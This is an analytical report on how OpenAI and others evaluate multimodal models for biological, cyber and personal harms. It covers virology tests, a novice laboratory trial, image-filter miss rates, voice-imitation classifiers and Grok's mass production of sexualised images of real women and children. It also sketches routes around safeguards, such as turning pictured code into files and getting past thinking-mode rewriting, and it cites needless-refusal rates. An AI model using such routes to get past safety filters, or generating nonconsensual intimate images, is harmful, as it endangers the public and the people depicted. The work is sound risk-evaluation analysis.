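The Virology Capabilities Test already includes pictures. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. According to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it measures practical help with troubleshooting virology laboratory experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material but could still be relevant to misuse.

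*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that 172 of the 279 questions in the second version of the Virology Capabilities Test, or about 62 per cent, require an image. A developer who tests only in text leaves those questions out. The developers of Beam, a new model, did this, and they warn readers not to treat the result as a score for the whole test. For the test as first published, *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reported an average of 22.1 per cent for expert virologists and 43.8 per cent for OpenAI's o3 model.

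OpenAI has tested models on a related set with pictures, made up of 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested beat the human average of 40 per cent, and that OpenAI's o3 did best. That average and the 22.1 per cent baseline come from different sets of questions, so the difference between them means little.

The models' lead over people also depends on the kind of question. The same OpenAI card includes 108 questions about published laboratory protocols to which the testers had added serious errors. The models had to explain briefly how to fix each protocol, and all scored below the median expert's 42 per cent. A high score on one troubleshooting test therefore does not show that a model troubleshoots better than an expert.

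None of these scores separates the contribution of the pictures from that of the text. Comparing a model's results on the 172 image questions with its results on the other 107 wouldn't separate them either, because the image questions may be harder or easier. A developer would have to ask the same questions with the picture, with a written description instead, and with neither.

The result would also depend on who wrote the description. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of the questions correctly with the picture, 55 per cent with an expert's description and 35 per cent with a novice's. Image input then adds 5 percentage points for an expert and 25 for a novice, because the picture replaces a description that the novice could not have written well. A test that used only experts' descriptions would miss most of the benefit to novices, the people OpenAI's High threshold is about. A developer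 could make this comparison without a laboratory and repeat it for each new model.

Even then, the result would cover only questions answered on a screen, where language models already help novices a great deal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to language models outperformed both people who had only the internet and experts on tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices gained much less in the one large trial that had them do the practical work.

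### A trial with 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on an eight-week experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers switched on. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience.

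Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with access to the models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). The table gives the success rate of the group with models divided by that of the group without, so a figure above 1 means the group with models succeeded more often.

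| Outcome | Ratio of success rates | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence of three tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Measuring small volumes | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The difference came closest to significance in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the group without them. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference in this task was significant (79.7 against 62.5 per cent).

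After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to the models multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 28 would succeed with the models by this estimate, though anything from 15 to 52 is compatible with the data. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they registered in advance.

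The result for the core sequence is weak evidence that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with models also got further through the individual steps of most tasks, even when they didn't finish.

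### Photographs, demonstrations and wrong answers

Participants could share photographs with the models. The researchers gave everyone a smartphone and, before the trial, a four-hour course on language models that included practice with image tools. At least 60 per cent of the group with models uploaded an image. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could not count images sent to Anthropic's Claude. Hong and colleagues do not describe participants using live video or spoken conversation, so the trial is not evidence about either.

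People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The odds of success were 0.95 times as high for each standard increase in the number of images, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52. This is some evidence against a large benefit from photographs, but participants decided when to send them. Those whose cells were dying had the most reason to ask for help, so their failures could have hidden a real benefit. Only randomly assigning participants to a version with or without image input would settle whether photographs help.

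When participants tried to assemble DNA, the problem was often the models' answers. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better biological knowledge, which a text test could have measured, might have corrected those errors, but a camera would not have.

Asked which resource had helped most, both groups named YouTube, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn sterile technique, or how to judge whether cells are healthy, better from a demonstration than from text. Novices may therefore gain as much from a model that shows them what to do as from one that sees what they have done, which would make generated pictures and video relevant as well as image input. But both groups could watch YouTube throughout, so the trial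 measured what the models added for people who already had demonstrations. To add much uplift, a model that generated demonstrations would have to improve on those videos, for instance by adapting its demonstrations to the user's equipment.

### What the 2025 results can show about late 2026

The success rate without models is the trial result most likely to remain valid as models change, since it doesn't depend on any model. Only 6.6 per cent of novices in that group completed the core sequence, despite having eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and the internet. A future model would have to help its user overcome the same practical difficulties. Outside the trial, the user would also have to obtain the materials and set up the laboratory, which the researchers did for the participants.

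The upper end of the interval, 2.62, should not serve as a limit for current systems. It is an estimate of the average effect of mid-2025 models on novices with brief training, who had access to GPT-5 only from 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that hindered DNA assembly, and users may have become better at asking for help. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, calls the trial a snapshot of mid-2025 capabilities and recommends repeating such studies regularly. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

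A new trial could also isolate the effect of voice and vision by giving one group the internet alone, another a model that accepts only typed questions, a third the same model with photographs, and a fourth the same model with live video and speech. At the 75 or so people per group that Hong and colleagues planned for, this would take about 300 participants, and the low completion rates suggest that the full sequence would need even more. Concentrating on growing cells would be cheaper. That task depends partly on judging how something looks, and more than half of the novices completed it without a model. With that many successes, a trial could detect a difference between typing and talking that a trial of the core sequence would almost certainly miss.

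## Testing image generators for biological and cyber capability

Image generators could help novices with laboratory work by showing them what to do. OpenAI has changed how it checks for this kind of help, as three of its releases show.

| Release | Biological capability | Cyber capability | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4o image generation, March 2025 | No new test | No new test | General filters for disallowed images |
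| Images 2.0, April 2026 | An expert reviewed generated images | No test, because image models can't run code | Those for a model at High |
| Images 2.5, September 2026 | Adapted questions; below High | Adapted questions; below High | Those for a model at High, as a precaution |

### GPT-4o's image output

ChatGPT's earlier image generator, DALL·E 3, was a separate diffusion model, which starts with random static and removes the noise over many steps until a picture remains. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes DALL·E 3's replacement as autoregressive, meaning it generates an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. OpenAI wrote that because GPT-4o itself generates the images, it "can use everything it knows" in them. It can also follow detailed instructions and include readable text.

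OpenAI recognised that these abilities brought new risks and warned that, without safety controls, the model could "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons". But a footnote in the same document states that the launch "did not trigger additional Preparedness evaluations" beyond the original ones for GPT-4o. OpenAI's 2023 framework, which used a compute trigger, was still in force and did not require the company to consider whether diagrams might help someone more than text would.

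This decision was defensible because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low for biological risk, and a model can't reliably draw a step that it doesn't know. But that rating came from written answers, and a drawing can make the same knowledge easier to use. Most people would rather build flat-pack shelves from pictures than from three paragraphs of text. If an expert had reviewed a few dozen of GPT-4o's diagrams, OpenAI would have had some evidence about whether they were accurate enough to add to the risk.

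OpenAI did test the safeguards, using an automated test built from thousands of conversations that outside testers wrote with the intention of producing disallowed images. It also used synthetic conversations and a set of text prompts meant to resemble real use. In the table, "filters" means the checks on the request and the finished image, and "refusals" means the chat model declining to start generating an image.

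| Source of the prompts | Not unsafe, filters only | Not unsafe, filters and refusals | Not needlessly refused, filters only | Not needlessly refused, filters and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Prompts resembling real use | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

With all safeguards on, about 29 in 1,000 of the outside testers' attempts produced a picture that broke OpenAI's rules. Letting the chat model refuse requests had reduced this from 45, but also raised needless refusals from 5.9 to 14.4 per cent. The rate of unsafe results was highest on prompts that resembled real use, at about 68 in 1,000.

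Twenty-nine gory cartoons and 29 accurate weapon schematics would both produce a score of 0.971.

### An expert's review of Images 2.0

By April 2026 OpenAI had a much stronger generator. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists better world knowledge, closer attention to instructions and the ability to produce dense text among the generator's improvements. It also describes a "thinking mode", in which the system can search the web and reason about the request before it draws. Novices can therefore ask for a poster about a process without knowing what the diagram should contain, because the system can look that up.

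This time OpenAI tested whether the images themselves could help a novice make a dangerous substance, such as a biotoxin (a poison from a living organism). It wrote prompts designed to produce such images, for example infographics, and a bioweapons expert checked the results. In "limited cases", the expert found them accurate enough to potentially help a novice, and OpenAI set its safeguards "as if this model were high capability in biology".

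This shows that an image generator can produce biological content that an expert considers risky. OpenAI had no direct evidence about this in 2025. The result doesn't prove that the 2025 decision was wrong, since Images 2.0 had more knowledge than GPT-4o and drew better.

The review is a weak measurement. OpenAI doesn't report the number of prompts, the proportion of images that worried the expert, whether the model made them in thinking mode, or whether OpenAI had switched off refusals first. Another expert might have disagreed about the borderline cases, and no novice tried to use the images. But OpenAI needed the review to decide on safeguards. A few worrying images are enough to justify treating the model as High if doing so wrongly would block some biology posters, while wrongly treating it as harmless could help someone make a toxin.

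OpenAI handled cybersecurity less well. It ran no capability test, arguing that image models can't create and execute code in a way that would let someone scale up attacks. Images 2.0 can't execute code, but a user could ask it for a picture of a short program and turn that into a file with ordinary text-recognition software. This would be clumsy, and a person would have to run every attempt, so automated attacks by an image model remain implausible. But OpenAI's cybersecurity category also includes exploiting vulnerabilities, and a person who is already attacking a system might need only one good piece of advice.

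OpenAI used the same argument for AI self-improvement, where it is more convincing. A model that speeds up AI research has to write and run many experiments, and producing code as images would be a very slow way to do that.

### The biology monitor

For biology, OpenAI wrote a version of its existing safety policy for images. A safety model applies the policy to pictures that users upload and those that Images 2.0 generates. Checking uploads matters because a user could upload a flawed diagram and ask the generator to correct it. OpenAI also combines the safety model's findings with automated and human reviews of conversations, and suspends some accounts when it finds continuing misuse.

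To test the monitor, OpenAI built a set of 772 images that fell into the biological risk category. OpenAI says the monitor's recall (the share of dangerous images it catches) and precision (the share of the images it blocks that are dangerous) were comparable to those of its similar systems for text, but doesn't give either figure.

The missing numbers leave a wide range of possible results. If the monitor caught 99 per cent of the 772 images, it would miss about 8. If it caught 87.3 per cent, the figure OpenAI gives for its general image check in standard mode, it would miss about 98. Precision can't be measured on dangerous images alone, because a monitor that blocks everything would score 100 per cent. OpenAI must therefore have included some harmless pictures, either within the 772 or in addition to them. The result would depend on how closely those pictures resembled dangerous ones,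 since a toxin diagram is easier to tell from a birthday card than from a page in a biology textbook.

### What the general filters missed

OpenAI published more detail about its test of the full set of safeguards. It used prompts designed to produce images that break its rules in any category it tracks, such as violence or sexual content. An automated grader judged each image ten times and took the consensus. OpenAI then checked which of the violating images its filters would have caught, either at the request stage or at the image stage.

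| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images, according to the grader | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Caught only by the request check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of violating images | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

OpenAI emphasises that about 99 per cent of the attempts ended safely in both modes. In thinking mode, the system more often turns a harmful request into a harmless picture, so it produced fewer violating images, and OpenAI had to run the prompts again to collect enough of them for the test. But the filters missed one in eight of these images, compared with about one in 25 in standard mode, perhaps because the thinking-mode images were subtler. If somebody found a reliable way to stop the system from rewriting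 harmful requests, thinking mode would depend much more on these filters.

With 27 misses out of 3,112, if each attempt had an independent 0.87 per cent chance of getting through, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 58 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures, and OpenAI's account suspensions should stop some people before they reach 100. Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that by November 2026 people were generating 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. If one request in ten million were for help with a weapon, there would be 400 such requests a week, and filters with the same miss rate would let through about three or four.

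The danger from three or four such pictures a week depends on their content, which this test didn't measure. The grader looked for policy violations, so a toxin diagram with an error that made the recipe useless would count the same as a correct one. OpenAI doesn't say which categories the 27 images belonged to, so they could all have been mildly gory. A capability test could establish how dangerous the worst missed image might be, and OpenAI would need that information to decide whether a miss rate of 0.87 per cent is acceptable for biology.

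Scores from different releases are also hard to compare. In September 2026 OpenAI ran a new test on Images 2.0 and two newer models, Images 2.5 Sunburst and the faster but less precise Flare. Unsafe images reached the user for 1.09 per cent of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41 per cent with Flare and 1.64 per cent with Images 2.0. The rate for Images 2.0 was nearly twice its April rate, possibly because the prompts, the grading or the safeguards had changed.

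The September results include no separate figure for biology. The closest category is wrongdoing, where the unsafe rate was 2.86 per cent for Sunburst and 3.27 per cent for Flare, compared with 2.45 per cent for Images 2.0. These differences could be due to chance.

### Images 2.5 and answers drawn as pictures

For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested cyber capability instead of relying on the argument about code, and it changed its approach to biology. In both fields, it adapted questions from its existing language model evaluations. For each question, OpenAI told the image model to generate a picture with a visible "scratchpad" for its reasoning and a final answer. It graded only the answer, using the same criteria as before.

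A harmless example might ask which of four changes would revive a yeast culture that has stopped growing. The model's image might look like a completed exam paper, with a few lines of working in a scratchpad and "Answer: C" at the bottom. If C is correct, the model gets the mark, even if the working is nonsense. The scratchpad is meant to bring out the model's full ability, because language models often answer hard questions better when they write out intermediate steps first.

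Neither Sunburst nor Flare crossed the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI kept the biology safeguards from Images 2.0 as a precaution, including the monitor with its image-specific policy. For self-improvement, it again relied on the argument about code.

OpenAI doesn't name the question sets or give any scores, so readers can't tell whether the models were close to either threshold. It also doesn't say whether it used versions that rarely refuse, so refusals may have lowered the scores.

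In sharp contrast, OpenAI had been treating all three of its GPT-5.6 text models as High in both biology and cybersecurity since July (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026), two months before Images 2.5. The image models may have less knowledge, or they may have knowledge that they can't express well in a drawing. The published results don't separate these explanations.

### How drawing could lower a score

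Suppose Halden releases an image generator, Tern Draw, that can also answer in text. In text it gets 70 of 100 biology questions right. When it has to draw its answers, the scratchpad has room for only a few lines of reasoning, and it works out only 55 correctly. It then draws one in ten of those correct answers illegibly or writes the wrong letter, so it scores about 50. If Halden treats a score of 60 as the sign that a model may be High, Tern Draw reaches that threshold only when it answers in text.

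Some of this loss would also affect a real user, since misspelt labels and wrong letters make a diagram less useful. The limited space for working in one picture is less of an obstacle. A determined user could ask for one step per picture and spread a problem over ten pictures, which would give the model far more room than it had in the test. A low score from a single picture could therefore understate how much the model can help someone over a longer session.

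Halden could easily measure much of the drawing error by including the correct answer in the prompt and asking Tern Draw only to reproduce it in the picture. If Tern Draw failed in 10 of 100 cases, drawing errors alone would lower its score by roughly 10%. Halden could measure the effect of the scratchpad by allowing several pictures per question and checking whether the score rose. OpenAI reports neither check, although either would make the results for Images 2.5 more convincing.

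When Images 2.0 is in thinking mode, a text model plans the picture using OpenAI's reasoning system and live web search, so the image can contain knowledge that the image model lacks. Testing the image model alone would miss that contribution. The judgement about GPT-Live's voice models had the same gap because it left out delegation. But a user could also ask the text model directly, so the combination matters most where a picture conveys something that the written answer doesn't.

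### Knowledge tests and expert review

The expert review for Images 2.0 was closer to that question. A good diagram of laboratory equipment could help someone even if the model that drew it would fail a biology exam, for instance because it had learned the standard layout from thousands of published figures. The drawn answers for Images 2.5 would miss this, because a picture of "Answer: C" conveys no more than the typed letter, and the grader gives no credit for a clear diagram or penalty for a misleading one.

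Adapted questions have other advantages. OpenAI can run hundreds of them on every new version, mark them the same way each time and compare the results with those of its text models. They also made cybersecurity testing practical. Expert review is slower and depends on the reviewer's judgement, and an expert who already knows a procedure may not notice which parts of a diagram would confuse a beginner.

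Because the methods measure different things, the results can't show that biological capability fell between April and September. Images 2.5 could have scored below High on written questions while producing better diagrams than Images 2.0. That is likely, since OpenAI says the newer generator has more accurate infographics. OpenAI was right to keep the biology safeguards, and an expert review of the new model's pictures would also have been useful. OpenAI reports no comparable precaution for cybersecurity, so its case there depends more on the adapted questions.

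Neither method measured how much a picture adds to what people can already get. The expert judged the images without comparing them with a written answer or a published figure. A developer could measure the difference with harmless tasks. Suppose Halden asks 120 novices to assemble a piece of filtering equipment. A third get only written instructions, a third also get a diagram by Tern Draw, and the rest get the instructions with a textbook diagram.

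| Materials | Novices who assemble it correctly |
|---|---|
| Text only | 10 of 40 |
| Text and generated diagram | 22 of 40 |
| Text and textbook diagram | 21 of 40 |

These invented results would mean that diagrams help a lot, but that Tern Draw's are no better than those anyone could find in a library. The generator would matter mainly for procedures that nobody has published good pictures of, or for equipment that differs from the textbook's. Halden could focus its expert reviews on those cases instead of asking about biology in general.

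### Images 2.6 and animated pictures

OpenAI released the next version on 4 November 2026, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*. OpenAI lists a separate system card for Images 2.6, which it describes in one line as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance (ways to trace where a picture came from). The listing includes no biology or cybersecurity results.

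Several of the new features would affect how to test the model. Mediasat reports that developers can now set how much it plans before it draws, with higher settings for images that have many elements or constraints. A biology test at the low setting could understate what the model can do, just as a spoken test of a voice model at its default reasoning effort could.

Images 2.6 also makes GIFs, short animations in which a series of drawn frames plays in a loop. ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) says that users can adjust the speed and edit individual frames. OpenAI advertises the feature for memes and brand mascots, but an animation can also show a hand movement that a still diagram can only suggest with arrows. A filter would have to detect a technique from the whole sequence, because each frame might look harmless by itself. This may be manageable because the model draws the frames on one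 sheet, which a monitor could check as a single picture.

Developers can also export finished pictures as SVG files. An SVG file is text that tells a browser which shapes to draw, and it can include small programs. Mediasat's description suggests that the system converts a picture after the model has drawn it, in which case the model may write no code. If the model did write these files, OpenAI's claim that image models can't create code would need to be re-examined, though the model still couldn't run them.

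### Whether the same reasoning covers video

The *Sora System Card* (2024), for OpenAI's first public video generator, has a short section on the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote there that it had no evidence of significant risk in cybersecurity, model autonomy, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It reasoned that these risks are closely tied to models that deal with computer systems, scientific knowledge or autonomous decisions, all of which it considered beyond Sora's scope. It did see a potential risk from persuasion, and pointed to safeguards such as limits on depicting public figures and ways to identify generated videos.

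This argument wasn't backed by a capability test, but readers could at least assess it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (September 2025) doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework, biology or cybersecurity. Persuasion was the only tracked category in which OpenAI had seen a potential risk from Sora, and OpenAI had removed it from the framework that April, so the company may have thought there was nothing left to discuss. It still tested Sora 2's filters against disallowed political persuasion as part of a test of general content safeguards, and they blocked 95.52 per cent of it.

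The 2024 argument may well have still applied to Sora 2. OpenAI listed more accurate physics, greater realism, synchronised sound and better control over style as improvements, none of which requires much knowledge of biology. A diffusion model trained on videos could produce a convincing laboratory scene in which the scientist adds the wrong liquid at the wrong time. A novice would be unlikely to notice the error, so the video could delay an attack more than it helped.

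OpenAI's Images 2.0 combined a picture generator with a reasoning system and drew on scientific knowledge, and an expert found some of its output worrying. A video generator built in the same way would no longer fit the description OpenAI gave of Sora in 2024. Video could also show things that still pictures convey poorly, such as how fast to stir a mixture or how to hold a pipette. Novices in the 2025 laboratory trial preferred YouTube, which makes this more plausible, although they were watching demonstrations by people who knew what they were doing.

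Asking a video generator to draw exam answers would be a poor test, because it might animate a technique correctly but be unable to write a legible sentence. Expert review would work better, and OpenAI already had most of what it needed to try this with Sora 2. To test the filters, it had run thousands of adversarial prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was trained to comply instead of refusing. It could have used that version to generate a few dozen clips of harmless laboratory techniques and asked a biologist whether a beginner could learn from them. The biologist would have to check the order and timing of the steps as well as what each frame showed.

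## Harms of voice and images outside the tracked categories

A video generator that gets every laboratory technique wrong can still make a believable clip of a real person doing something she never did. Tests of its biological and cyber capabilities would correctly show no cause for alarm. The clip harms one person, but developers wrote their safety frameworks for events that kill or ruin many people at once.

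### Why the thresholds miss these harms

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company's Frontier Governance Framework sets much lower thresholds for systemic risk, which it defines as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

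Harms to individuals can exceed the threshold in total and still not qualify. Suppose criminals use a voice model to take 2,000 dollars from each of 600,000 people. The total is 1.2 billion dollars, but it is taken in 600,000 separate calls, and money taken from a bank account may not count as property damage anyway. If a million women found fake nude pictures of themselves online, that would not qualify either, because no property is damaged and nobody has necessarily died.

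These harms also require very little of the knowledge that capability tests measure. A model can copy a voice without understanding chemistry, and a model that fails every hacking task may be able to remove the clothes from a person in a photograph. A text-only model can do neither, so its test results contain no information about these abilities that a developer could reuse.

In 2024, OpenAI covered the new harms of GPT-4o's voice separately in the system card from the four categories its framework then tracked. Outside testers looked for fraud, impersonation and the identification of people, among many other things, and OpenAI turned some of their findings into quantitative tests.

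### Imitating a user's voice

During testing, OpenAI saw rare cases in which GPT-4o unintentionally answered in a voice that resembled the user's own. The GPT-4o System Card doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that a native speech model receives both the user's voice and its own preset voice as audio in the same conversation, and sometimes continues with the wrong one. This is less likely in a pipeline, because its speech synthesiser receives only text.

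An accidental imitation is unsettling but usually harmless. OpenAI was more worried about deliberate use. If people could upload a recording of somebody and have GPT-4o speak in that voice, they could commit fraud or spread false information. OpenAI therefore allowed only preset voices, made with actors, and trained the model to keep to the one in its instructions. The classifier on the outgoing audio is a second barrier.

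In OpenAI's tests in English, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation (a recall of 1.0), and about 4 in 100 of its alarms were false (a precision of 0.96). In other languages, recall was the same and precision was 0.95. The tests included clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, the most important failure here.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of clips behind these figures, and a classifier that caught all of 300 deviations could still have a true miss rate of about 1 per cent. Precision also depends on how common the wrong voice is. If half the clips in a test of 200 had the wrong voice, a classifier with these scores would flag those 100 and about 4 of the others. In real use, where the wrong voice is rare, the same false alarm rate would cut off around 400 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. OpenAI's actual rate may be far lower, but it can't be worked out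 from the published scores. The company acknowledges that it disconnects more conversations than necessary when people speak languages other than English.

These results cover only the safeguard. OpenAI published no measurement of how closely GPT-4o could copy a voice with the classifier switched off, so readers don't know how much harm someone could do by bypassing it.

### Identifying a speaker

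Speech input adds a privacy risk because a model might identify a stranger from their voice. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify a speaker by voice, unless the recording itself names the speaker or the words are a famous quotation. The model should attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln, whoever is reading it aloud, but refuse to name a celebrity who is saying an ordinary sentence.

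| Share of correct responses | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to identify a speaker by voice | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Answering when an answer is allowed | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Questions about a speaker's personal traits | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Improper identifications fell from 17 in 100 to 2 in 100. The result for personal traits is weaker, with the released version still getting about one in six answers wrong. The model should decline to guess at traits a voice can't reveal, such as intelligence or religion, and answer cautiously about those it might reveal, such as an accent.

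The first row measures whether the model agrees to answer, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the early version named the right person. A developer would want that figure before deciding how serious the remaining 2 per cent is. Somebody could use a model that recognises people well for surveillance, while a model that recognises them badly might attach an innocent person's name to a recording of a threat.

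### Scam calls

The preset-voice rule makes it hard to imitate a victim's daughter, but many frauds don't require a familiar voice. A caller who claims to work for the bank only has to sound calm and competent. In October 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, listed an automated voice with a supposed job offer as one of two common kinds of scam call. Such calls may still be simple recordings, but a voice model could also respond to the victim's questions and doubts.

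OpenAI's testers explored fraud, but the GPT-4o card has no score for how well the model could persuade someone to hand over money. The closest item is a task in the autonomy tests, "simple software engineering in service of fraud". The model had to build software that passes requests to OpenAI's service, so the task measured programming and involved no victim.

A low success rate per call would be only partly reassuring. If a gang's system makes 100,000 calls at 10 pence each and one call in 500 succeeds, the gang spends 10,000 pounds and defrauds 200 people. If each victim loses 1,000 pounds, the gang steals 200,000 pounds. An assessment would therefore need to establish how often the deception works, how much a call costs and how many calls an account can make.

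Fraud is particularly hard for transcript filters to detect. A request to confirm an account number reads the same whether it comes from a bank or a thief, and the developer usually can't tell which of them is paying for the call. Telephone companies may be better placed to notice one number calling thousands of strangers. In September 2026 Ofcom opened investigations into two telephone companies, Vonage Business and Voxbone, over concerns that people were misusing their numbers, including for scams.

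### Emotional reliance

Some of GPT-4o's early testers talked to it in ways that suggested they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these cases harmless in themselves but thought a human-sounding voice could make people more likely to treat a model as a person. It suggested that a model's companionship might help lonely people but might also reduce their need for other people. A model that remembers personal details and carries out tasks could make users more dependent on it. OpenAI did not measure any of these effects in 2024 but promised to study them.

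*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) reports on a randomised trial by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Participants in a third of the conditions used text. The others spoke to the model, which had instructions to behave either professionally (the neutral voice) or warmly and expressively (the engaging voice). The researchers also varied the subject of the conversations, from a free choice of topic to set questions about the participant's own life.

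They measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5. They also measured problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life. Except for the minutes, the figures in the table are differences from the text group, adjusted for how long people used the chatbot.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average use per day | 4.35 minutes | 5.56 minutes | 6.16 minutes |
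| Loneliness | – | 0.04 lower | 0.03 lower |
| Emotional dependence | – | 0.07 lower | 0.11 lower |
| Problematic use | – | 0.03 lower | 0.04 lower |

For the same amount of use, people who talked to the model did slightly better than people who typed. All six differences were statistically significant, but the largest was only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

The advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot more. Heavy users with the neutral voice spent less time with other people and had more problematic use than heavy users with text. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot longer each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to longer use, and people who are becoming lonely or attached may talk to the chatbot more for that reason.

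Adjusting for time may also hide part of voice's effect. The researchers assigned voice at random, and people with the engaging voice spent 1.8 minutes a day longer with the model than people with text, though some of this may be because speech is slower. Fang and colleagues report an association of 0.10 between daily use and dependence. If that figure is per minute, the extra use would go with 0.18 points more dependence, more than the 0.11 points by which the engaging voice seemed to reduce it. A developer deciding whether to release a voice would care about the total effect, including that of any extra time people spend with the model.

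The trial can't separate the effects of sound and manner either, because the instructions for the two voices changed what the model said as well as how it spoke, while the text group had ChatGPT's ordinary behaviour. There was no group without a chatbot. Use averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, whereas the people OpenAI worried about in 2024 might talk for hours. The trial is decent evidence that a few minutes of conversation a day did not make most people more dependent than typing did, but it provides little evidence beyond that.

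OpenAI began to test its models for this problem later that year. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, gives the share of responses that stayed within the company's rules on unhealthy attachment. The default ChatGPT model of 15 August scored 0.507, and the version that replaced it on 3 October, after work with more than 170 mental health experts, scored 0.976. As in the later GPT-Live tests, OpenAI had chosen difficult cases, so the scores don't measure how often responses broke the rules in ordinary use. OpenAI tested the August model only after the public had used it for seven weeks.

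In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* confirmed that the baseline evaluations in the company's pre-release safety review now included emotional reliance. OpenAI made this change fifteen months after the GPT-4o card described the problem, without making emotional reliance a tracked category. Because of the change, OpenAI had a score to publish for GPT-Live-1.

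The test grades individual responses, so it can miss dependence that develops over weeks. A voice model could give an acceptable answer every time and still be so pleasant to talk to that a lonely person stops calling her friends. The trial measured people and took a month, which is too slow to repeat for each update but would be possible for a major new voice system.

### Grok's image editing on X

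The social network X has included the chatbot Grok in its service since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). By late 2025, users could have Grok alter a photograph of a real person with a short written request. On 31 December, Elon Musk, whose companies run both X and Grok, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then began asking the chatbot to undress women and children in photographs, and X didn't restrict the feature until 8 January, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*.

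Estimates of the number of images depend on who is counted. The Decoder, citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. LexisNexis (2026) reports the watchdog's own estimate of three million images of women and children. At least 23,000 were child sexual abuse material, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

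A model that has never learned a private person's face would need both image input and image output to turn a holiday photograph of her into a fake nude, because without image input it would depict a stranger and without image output it could only describe the photograph. A developer who assesses each new modality separately could miss this harm, even with good tests.

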